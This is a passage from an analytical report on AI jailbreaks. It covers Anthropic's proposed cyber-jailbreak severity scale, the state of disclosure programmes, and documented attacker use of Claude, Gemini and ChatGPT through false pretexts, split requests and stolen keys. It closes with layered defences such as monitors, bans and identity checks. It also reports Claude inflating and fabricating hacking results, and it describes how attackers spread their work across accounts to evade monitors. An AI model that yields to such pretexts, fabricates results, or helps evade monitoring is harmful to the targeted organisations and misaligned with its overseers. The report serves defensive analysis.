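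That argument is sound for subjects the classifiers cover. On other subjects, protection depends much more on the model's own refusals, so getting past them is a real failure, even if not a catastrophic one. Anthropic's definition is also hard for outsiders to prove a jailbreak meets. To show meaningful help with a cyberattack, a researcher would have to obtain and publish something dangerous, which responsible researchers avoid doing.

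By the end of June, Anthropic was using the word "jailbreak" more broadly. It described "minor" jailbreaks that get only as far as the safety margin, and said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were of this kind. Under the definition it had earlier given SecurityWeek, these would not have counted as jailbreaks. The broader usage is better because it lets a developer admit that someone got past a safeguard and then discuss how much that mattered.

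Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July tests found none on Fable 5, although by then the model had its new classifier. Narrower failures did occur, since 11 old jailbreaks worked for 0DIN on the day of release.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode showed that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive work. The partners included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had written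 the disputed report.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines the initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public information or other models offer the same help | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
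| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

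Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level work but needs dozens of careful attempts would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the few correct answers.

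Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed finding. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

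### How publication changes the score

If *C*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability, the total is

*S* = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*.

Publication directly affects only *D*. A jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter and the developer has *D* = 0. Once somebody posts it online, *D* rises to its maximum and the total rises by the same amount. The score for weaponization should stay where it was, because the scale measures that effort from the point at which the attacker already has the method. (If someone also publishes a tool that does the work automatically, *W* will rise too.)

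Adding the scores may look like a strange way to combine them, since a danger that is both grave and public seems worse than the sum of its parts. The exponential levels make up for this. Suppose that each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor *r*. Then

risk ∝ *r*^(*C* + *B* + *W* + *D*) = *r*^*C* × *r*^*B* × *r*^*W* × *r*^*D*,

so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. If each point doubled the risk, a publication that added two points would make the jailbreak four times as dangerous, whatever its other scores. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", so this is an idealised version. In practice the levels also cover ranges of totals, and publication might move one jailbreak up a level while leaving another where it was.

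The formula would give a serious total to a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new (*C* = 0) if it scored high on the other three axes. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that rates any jailbreak with zero capability gain CJS-0, whether or not it has been published. The Amazon researchers' method is a likely example. The press had described it in some detail by mid-June, so its discoverability was high, but it would still be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

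The public DeepSeek jailbreak described earlier was broad and easy to use, so it would score high on every axis except possibly capability gain. Its severity level would depend on whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro could help an attacker do anything that other available tools could not. The scale's allowance for jailbreaks with no quick fix would also apply to any downloaded copies of the model.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

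Capability gain also changes over time as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, the attacker's gain would have been very large. If a jailbreak made a model find the same flaw today, the gain would be zero because Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

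A jailbreak's score can thus rise or fall after it is found. Publishing it raises the score at once. The score falls, usually more slowly, if other tools become able to do the same work or the flaws the jailbreak reveals become common knowledge. A published jailbreak that the developer hasn't fixed should be most dangerous early on, when many people can use it and few other tools offer the same help.

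SecurityBrief New Zealand points out that this shifting baseline matters when judging whether a jailbreak creates a new risk. It matters less when judging overall risk. Attackers can still use Log4Shell against an organisation that never installed the fix, and a score of zero means only that the jailbreak doesn't improve their chances. If a freely available model became as good at writing exploits as Fable 5, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would score much lower, even though defenders would be in more danger. A government that followed only the scores could wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

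A severity rating also needs a specified baseline. Anthropic compares what a jailbreak makes possible with what other "widely available" models can do, but what those models will do often depends on whether someone has jailbroken them too. If a rival's model can find a certain flaw only when jailbroken, it is unclear whether it should count as an existing tool. If it did, one developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of every other developer's models.

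### Weak points of the scale

Developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own products. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) lists this as one of three main problems with how researchers report jailbreaks, along with missing reporting channels and overly broad non-disclosure agreements. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. Developers' severity rubrics are often secret and inconsistent, and a finding that one company rates as top severity might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that despite those contacts, companies contest the severity of what FAR.AI finds and decide for themselves when to fix it.

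A published scale helps because an outside expert can check a score against the stated criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this one. The rule that assessors may only raise the initial level is also meant to limit self-serving judgements, but it applies only after somebody has assigned the four scores. Capability gain is the most important of these, since a zero there ends the assessment, and it also requires the most judgement. A developer that wanted to dismiss a jailbreak could score its capability gain as zero at that first step without breaking any rule.

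Anthropic wrote the scale just after a costly suspension, and by its own account of the facts, both jailbreaks that had made headlines would probably rate CJS-0. Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do is a sensible principle. But Anthropic had already used that comparison to defend Fable 5 on the day of the directive, so a score from the same company gives people who doubt its verdict little reason to change their minds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert should hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and published statistics would show how often they did.

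The zero score for confidential jailbreaks could also mislead. It measures only how easily an attacker could learn of the jailbreak from the reporter. Even if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, someone else may find it independently, and neither the reporter nor the developer would necessarily know. A post on X could also quickly raise the score from zero to the maximum, so a developer that delayed repairs because of a low score would be taking a risk.

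The scale has no separate score for transfer between models. Breadth counts the tasks and targets for which a jailbreak works, and none of the four scores rises if it works on five companies' models instead of one. Yet such a jailbreak is harder to deal with, because every company has to repair its own system and an attacker can move to whichever is slowest. Transfer could even lower the rating if an assessor read the scale literally, because a jailbreak that unlocked similar help from several widely available models might suggest that Fable 5 added little to what attackers already had. Assessors can raise the final level for such a case, but Anthropic's examples of reasons for doing so don't include transfer.

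The scale covers cyber misuse only, so it would not apply to Pliny's examples on chemistry and explosives. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. But jailbreaks are less consistent than software flaws, which normally behave the same way in every copy of the affected version. A jailbreak may work on one try in five and stop working when the developer adjusts a classifier, so its score needs a date.

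In November 2026, after Anthropic's draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale should make developers' ratings easier to compare. However, this one is still a proposal from the companies whose products it would rate, and a shared scale doesn't settle who should do the scoring.

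### Reporting a jailbreak

A severity score is useful only if developers hear about jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report security flaws to companies. Anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

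Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this programme much more open than usual. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of pressure after the suspension, since the danger from these weapons is hardly smaller.

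Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Companies may have a legal motive for not engaging with such reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence later.

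The software industry had a similar dispute decades ago. The usual compromise, called coordinated disclosure, gives a company a few months to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has received reports, contacted all the affected companies and published advisories after the fixes, so no single company can bury a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would also grade them, pay the finders and publish how long each developer took to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute has likewise compared the reporting of jailbreaks with that of software bugs. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process.

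Parts of this system already exist inside the industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as one example. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. If the companies keep these promises, other developers should learn sooner about jailbreaks that transfer between models. Neither arrangement lets the public see how often jailbreaks occur or how long repairs take.

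Coordinated disclosure works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws because it relies on the fix removing most of the danger of publishing. A repaired classifier may still miss variants of the published method, other companies' models may have the same weakness, and nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. To account for some of this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Outsiders can't repeat a test without the prompts, so this loses some scientific value, but it seems reasonable when copying a working jailbreak takes so little skill.

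Without a channel they trust, researchers may sell a jailbreak, publish it or keep it to themselves. On 24 July Pliny claimed to be withholding a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models. The claim is hard to assess because outsiders can't test the method. FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak that it could detect counts only slightly against the claim, since the testers relied mostly on public techniques. Pliny's June claim about Fable 5 had involved much less than it first appeared to, at least on Anthropic's account. If the July claim is true, withholding the method keeps it from most attackers for now but also prevents developers from fixing the vulnerability.

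## Jailbroken models in real attacks

Attackers have little reason to report a jailbreak that works for them, so most public evidence of what they do comes from security companies that watch criminal forums and AI developers that investigate their own users. This evidence leaves little doubt that attackers got help from models with safeguards in 2025 and 2026, sometimes for weeks at a time. It includes much less about whether any particular jailbreak kept working after publication or on a newer model.

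### Trim's attack-testing tool

One case bears on both questions. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, followed a Russian-speaking user of a cybercrime forum known as Trim. Maor works for the security company Cato Networks, and news stories about Trim draw on this research. In March 2026 Trim posted a guide to getting around the safety filters of Claude Opus. On 21 June Trim returned to advertise AI Pentest Checker, a tool that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to search websites for flaws.

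Trim's methods had therefore been public, at least among criminals, for about three months when the tool appeared. (Maor dates the guide to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March.) Maor doesn't say which version of Opus the guide was for. It was probably earlier than Opus 4.8, in which case the methods may have kept working after they were published and on a newer model. But Maor writes that Trim had been refining them since March, so the tool may have relied on variants.

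Most of the evidence that the methods worked comes from Trim, who claimed that one of them succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Another forum user vouched for the guide, but Maor reports no test by Cato. Trim's claim is believable, since 91 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Opus 4.8. The tool may also have needed little jailbreaking, because defenders routinely ask for help in judging how serious a website's flaws are. It used GLM-5, an open-weight model, to write reports on how to exploit the flaws, perhaps because Claude refused or because GLM-5 was cheaper. The March guide had already recommended GLM-5 and other models for requests that Claude kept refusing, so Trim evidently didn't expect the jailbreaks to work every time.

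The tool ran on Opus 4.8, so it is not evidence that anyone had jailbroken Fable 5. Trim claims to have adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt for it. Maor stresses this claim and calls the prompt the main mechanism telling Fable 5 what it must never do. That overstates what a leak could give an attacker, who would still have to get past Fable 5's separate classifiers.

It is also unclear how much of a business the tool was. Maor describes it as commercially deployed, but Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money from it. Maor doesn't mention any paying customers, victims or action by Anthropic against Trim.

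### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides much better evidence of harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software for a user, to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

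The group got past Claude's training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. This counts as a jailbreak under Anthropic's broad definition, but it differs from the fixed prompts that 0DIN replays. A false story is harder to block than a known prompt because honest customers describe their work the same way.

Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then, the safeguards had failed for long enough to let the group into several organisations, though Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began. It later improved its cyber classifiers but doesn't report whether the same deception would still get past them.

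Even after the group got past the safeguards, Claude was unreliable at hacking. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging models from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

### Misuse of Claude since then

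Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company says the espionage group's way of organising a largely automated operation had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It doesn't say that these attackers used the same deception, or that the deception still worked after it was published in November 2025.

In one of the report's cyber cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or its military drones. In another, a lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14. In a third, criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology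 provider.

Anthropic does not explain how these attackers got past Claude's safeguards, or whether they always had to. Several stole legitimate customers' access keys and so paid nothing for Claude. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Those periods are how long the stolen access lasted, which may differ from how long any jailbreak worked. Whatever safeguards were active did not prevent the attacks in that time.

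All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, which fits tests in which Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks much better than older models did. However, customers could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, and investigations take time. Attackers also had less chance to learn how to misuse it than with Opus.

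Evidence from the criminal market is similar and equally preliminary. In June, the security company ZeroFox found someone on the messaging service Telegram claiming to have jailbreaks for Claude 4.6, Opus 4.8 and nearly every other major model. It found no such offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 had only just come out, so the lack of offers may only mean that sellers hadn't caught up.

At least one criminal who had stolen keys from an AI vendor tried to use a stronger model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The attempt suggests that some attackers think the best models are worth considerable effort, and that they may try to steal access instead of jailbreaking the public version.

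### Gemini and ChatGPT

In November 2025, Google published one of the few cases in which the same bypass clearly worked for some time. An attacker asked Gemini for help with a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then tried a false pretext, which worked, and kept using it for several weeks for different kinds of attack work. Google eventually disabled the attacker's assets.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on attackers' use of AI, also described Android malware called PROMPTSPY in May. The malware sent Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a fixed prompt, intended to get past Gemini's safety filters, to find out how to operate the victim's phone. Most safeguards would have no reason to block the request, because the prompt was mainly about the position of things on a screen. Still, the design shows why old models matter, because a jailbreak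 that fails on a newer model remains useful for as long as the developer keeps the old one in service.

A single person can also sustain such an operation. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who began using a jailbroken Gemini in September 2025. The model wrote posts for a political Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, set up computer infrastructure and helped guess victims' passwords.

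OpenAI's published cyber cases are older. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that apparently belonged to Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with malware. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the model blocked direct requests, and the criminals then asked for help with separate pieces of code. If each piece was harmless and widely available, then arguably this was not a jailbreak and the safeguards worked as intended, even though the criminals still saved time.

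OpenAI concluded overall in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that attackers used AI to speed up old methods and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. That report predates GPT-5.5 and the stronger cyber safeguards that came with it and its successors. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern scams and influence operations, so neither report can show how well the newer safeguards have stood up to real attackers.

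### How long the bypasses lasted

The reports vary in what they disclose about each case, and most leave out details that would help to judge durability.

| Case | Model | Reported duration | What ended it | Was the bypass already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim's tool | Claude Opus, then Opus 4.8 | About three months from guide to tool | No end reported | Yes, on a criminal forum |
| Espionage campaign | Claude, version not stated | Start not stated; ten-day investigation after detection | Account bans | Not stated |
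| Hacktivist | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | A month on stolen keys | Action by Anthropic, not specified | Not stated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | About three weeks on one stolen key | Account bans | Not stated |
| False pretext on Gemini | Gemini, version not stated | Several weeks | Google disabled the attacker's assets | Not stated; the attacker apparently found it by trial |
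| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not stated | Google disabled the attacker's assets | Not stated |

In none of these cases does the developer say that a fix stopped the attacker. Where the reports explain how the activity ended, the developer had closed accounts or disabled other assets. Banning a user doesn't stop the jailbreak from working for anyone else who knows it, so the jailbreaks probably remained usable for longer than these durations. Google found in May that attackers were automating the creation and replacement of accounts, which makes it easier for a banned user to return with the same jailbreak.

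A developer that repairs a published jailbreak within a day may still be too late to prevent an attack, because an attack can take less than six hours. CyberInsider, summarising Google's September report, describes a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in that time. When the report came out, Google had not seen attackers fully automate the process of finding an unknown flaw and exploiting it in a real target. By November it was warning of systems that analyse software updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack without human involvement, according to Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026). Google's chief threat analyst said that such attacks rely on unfixed flaws and speed, not on groundbreaking methods.

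### Why threat reports are an incomplete record

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. If a jailbreak evades the classifiers and every later check, developers have nothing to investigate, so the most durable jailbreaks are probably the least likely to appear in a threat report. This also limits what can be concluded from Anthropic's clean record for Fable 5. If five attackers had jailbroken the model and Anthropic had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each one, it would have had about a 17 per cent chance of missing all five (0.7⁵).

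The reports also lack the totals needed to calculate a failure rate. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only attackers who were caught, so readers can't tell from it how many were not. The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many users got past a safeguard, because a developer may ban someone whose requests all failed.

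Evidence from criminal markets has a different bias, because sellers want their products to sound powerful. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service advertised as having its own model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones. One group in Anthropic's September report sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. A buyer who boasts of having a jailbroken Claude may therefore never have used Claude. Security companies also have some incentive to take alarming claims at face value, because they sell protection against such threats. Maor arguably did this with the leaked system prompt.

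Many attackers don't need to jailbreak a closed model. They can run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, as Trim advised, or use one with weak safeguards, such as the DeepSeek model that failed FAR.AI's test. They can also ask a closed model for legitimate-looking work that its policy allows. Fewer reported jailbreaks of Claude or ChatGPT could therefore mean that safeguards improved, or that attackers found easier ways to get the same help.

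Investigators who start from an attack often can't tell how the attacker got an AI model to help. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. Based on the style of the code, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. It did not believe the model was Gemini but did not identify it, so there is no way to know whether the criminals had defeated a safeguard, used a model that had none, or asked for something that looked like ordinary security research.

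## What other layers add when a refusal or classifier fails

An attacker who gets past a refusal or a classifier gets some help from the model, but a serious attack needs sustained help. In its safety case for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that useful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. OpenAI is therefore less concerned about a jailbreak that works on only one task.

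OpenAI is mainly concerned about three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It thinks that mid-tier states and criminal groups currently lack the skills, staff, equipment and money for such operations, and that GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily remove those obstacles. This argument is weaker for lesser crimes, such as moderately skilled groups attacking poorly defended systems in bulk, which OpenAI also wants to stop, because those attacks probably need fewer steps.

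### The arithmetic of a long attack

Suppose each turn of an attack has an independent probability *p* of getting past the safeguards. The chance that all *n* turns get through is then *p*ⁿ. A classifier that blocks only one harmful turn in 20 would therefore stop most 50-turn attacks, because all 50 turns would get through only about 8 per cent of the time. If it blocked one turn in 100, they would all get through about 61 per cent of the time.

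OpenAI says that if each turn of an attack needs a separate jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially with the number of turns. That is true if a single block forces the attacker to start over. If each jailbreak has a 95 per cent chance of working, the attacker would need 13 attempts on average to complete a 50-turn attack, and about 28,500 to complete a 200-turn one. But if the attacker can reword a blocked request and carry on, the number of requests needed rises only in proportion to the length of the attack, averaging about 53 for 50 turns and 211 for 200.

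The effect of repeated blocks depends on what the developer does with the account. If the developer closed an account at its third block, the attacker in this example would have about an even chance of finishing 50 turns, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing 200. The classifier and the ban protect much better together than either does alone, at least until the attacker opens another account and continues from where the last one stopped.

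### How a universal jailbreak changes the arithmetic

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that success on one turn says nothing about the next. With a universal jailbreak, success on the first few turns makes success on the rest likely. Suppose an attacker has a probability *u* of holding a jailbreak that works on every turn, and otherwise faces the independent odds. The chance of completing the attack is then

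*P* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*p*ⁿ.

| Turns needed | Independent, 95% per turn | Independent, 99% per turn | 10% chance of a universal jailbreak, otherwise 95% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 64% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 17% |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 13% | 10% |

In the last column, the chance of success never falls below 10 per cent, however long the attack. Publication raises *u* close to 1 for everyone who has seen the jailbreak, until the developer repairs it. The length of an attack is therefore good protection only against people who don't have a universal jailbreak. A real universal jailbreak may sometimes fail, but even if it worked only 99.9 per cent of the time on each turn, all 200 turns of an attack would get through about 82 per cent of the time. This is a practical concern, because the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, some of which kept working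 through long tasks.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI widened its threat model to include repeated attempts, stolen accounts of trusted users, and harmful projects made up of steps that its policy would allow one by one. OpenAI still prioritizes reusable jailbreaks, but it also tracks a single-task jailbreak if the task is an important step towards severe harm. That seems right for a more capable model, because finding one unknown flaw in widely used software can be most of the work of an attack.

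### What the monitor's 80.6 per cent means

The same problem affects the two-tier monitor around GPT-5.6, which caught 80.6 per cent of the cases in a hard cyber test and missed 19.4 per cent. If an attack contained three harmful exchanges and the monitor's misses were independent, all three would get through about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the misses shared a single cause, the figure would stay near 19.4 per cent.

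OpenAI's detailed results suggest that the check on prompts and the check on the model's answers miss some of the same cyber cases. The company reports a separate figure for each check, along with an overall figure that presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |
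| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |

On this reading, checking the prompt caught about half of the biology cases that the answer check missed, but only about 4 per cent of the missed cyber cases. One likely reason is that dual-use security work looks harmless in both the prompt and the answer, so a second check by much the same system adds little.

OpenAI built the test behind the 80.6 per cent figure from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in use, so the figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would catch a real attacker. These are difficult cases, and the monitor may well catch a larger share of clumsy misuse. But the figure could be far too high for an attacker who adapts, because the test examples are fixed and an attacker can change a blocked request, try again, and keep using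 whatever works. If five versions of a request each had an independent 19.4 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would do so about 66 per cent of the time.

After a jailbreak becomes public, the monitor might catch almost none of its uses until the monitor is repaired, and then catch almost all exact copies. Its score on the fixed test might barely change over the same period.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

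A developer can also look for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign this way, after the group behind it had already deceived Claude. A jailbreak designed to get one request past a classifier does not by itself hide a long series of suspicious requests.

Attackers can delay detection by spreading their work over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that attackers who did this could take more than twice as many actions before a standard monitor detected them. They built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model analyzes them together to determine whether they belong to one campaign.

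In simulated traffic, this monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of campaigns, compared with 75 per cent for a standard monitor with a similar rate of false alarms. It also caught them earlier and added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. During two months of red-teaming, it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused variants of the same method on different accounts. This is encouraging for published jailbreaks, since hundreds of people copying one method should produce a noticeable group of similar requests.

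The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and they don't consider the problem of distributed misuse solved. Their simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a popular commercial service probably has far more. A review that takes a day is also too slow for attacks like the credential-theft operation Google described, which took less than six hours to build and launch.

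### Stricter limits and bans

When an account looks risky, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or close it. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to high-risk accounts, refusing most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. The monitors also process more context for these users.

After a jailbreak is published, a developer can still use an account's history to decide whether to apply stricter refusals. But a jailbreak that defeats the ordinary refusals may also defeat the stricter ones, and a new account has no history to use.

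Developers can't simply ban everyone a classifier flags. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 80 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the flags would be mistakes. Several flags on one account are better evidence, but a professional penetration tester will also trigger several. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason. Businesses that build products on its models can label each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

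Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to measure what bans contribute. One group of red-teamers attacks the other safeguards without losing their accounts, but the developer tells them each time they would have been banned. A second group measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If the first group spends *t* hours and would have received *b* bans, and each new account takes *c* hours, the total cost to an attacker is

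*T* = *t* + *bc*.

If a search for a jailbreak takes six hours and triggers ten bans, and each new account takes five hours to set up, the total is 56 hours. Somebody who copies a published jailbreak avoids most of this, because they need almost no search time and a method that works is rarely flagged. Bans therefore slow the search for a new jailbreak more than they prevent the use of a known one.

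They also do little if attackers can easily get new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) warns that a determined attacker could rotate accounts to evade a monitor that tracks users, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks. Those checks wouldn't have stopped the hacktivist who spent a month using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

### Identity-checked access for defenders

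If a developer can verify who some of its users are, it can restrict everyone else more tightly. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a system in which approved defenders meet fewer classifier blocks when they analyse malware, look for flaws or check that a fix works. The system still blocks them from stealing login details, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable.

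Astra's results show how much depends on verification. OpenAI compared ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Mock attacks on computer systems | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

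A published jailbreak doesn't give an attacker a verified identity, and without one the attacker still faces the full set of blocks. However, the model that ordinary customers use already has the capabilities that verification unlocks. A good enough jailbreak could give access to them without an identity check, so identity verification still depends on the classifiers.

Approved accounts also become worth stealing. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security. Under May's scheme, organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving up a password. These measures don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model, but some limits still apply. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the tasks.

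### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

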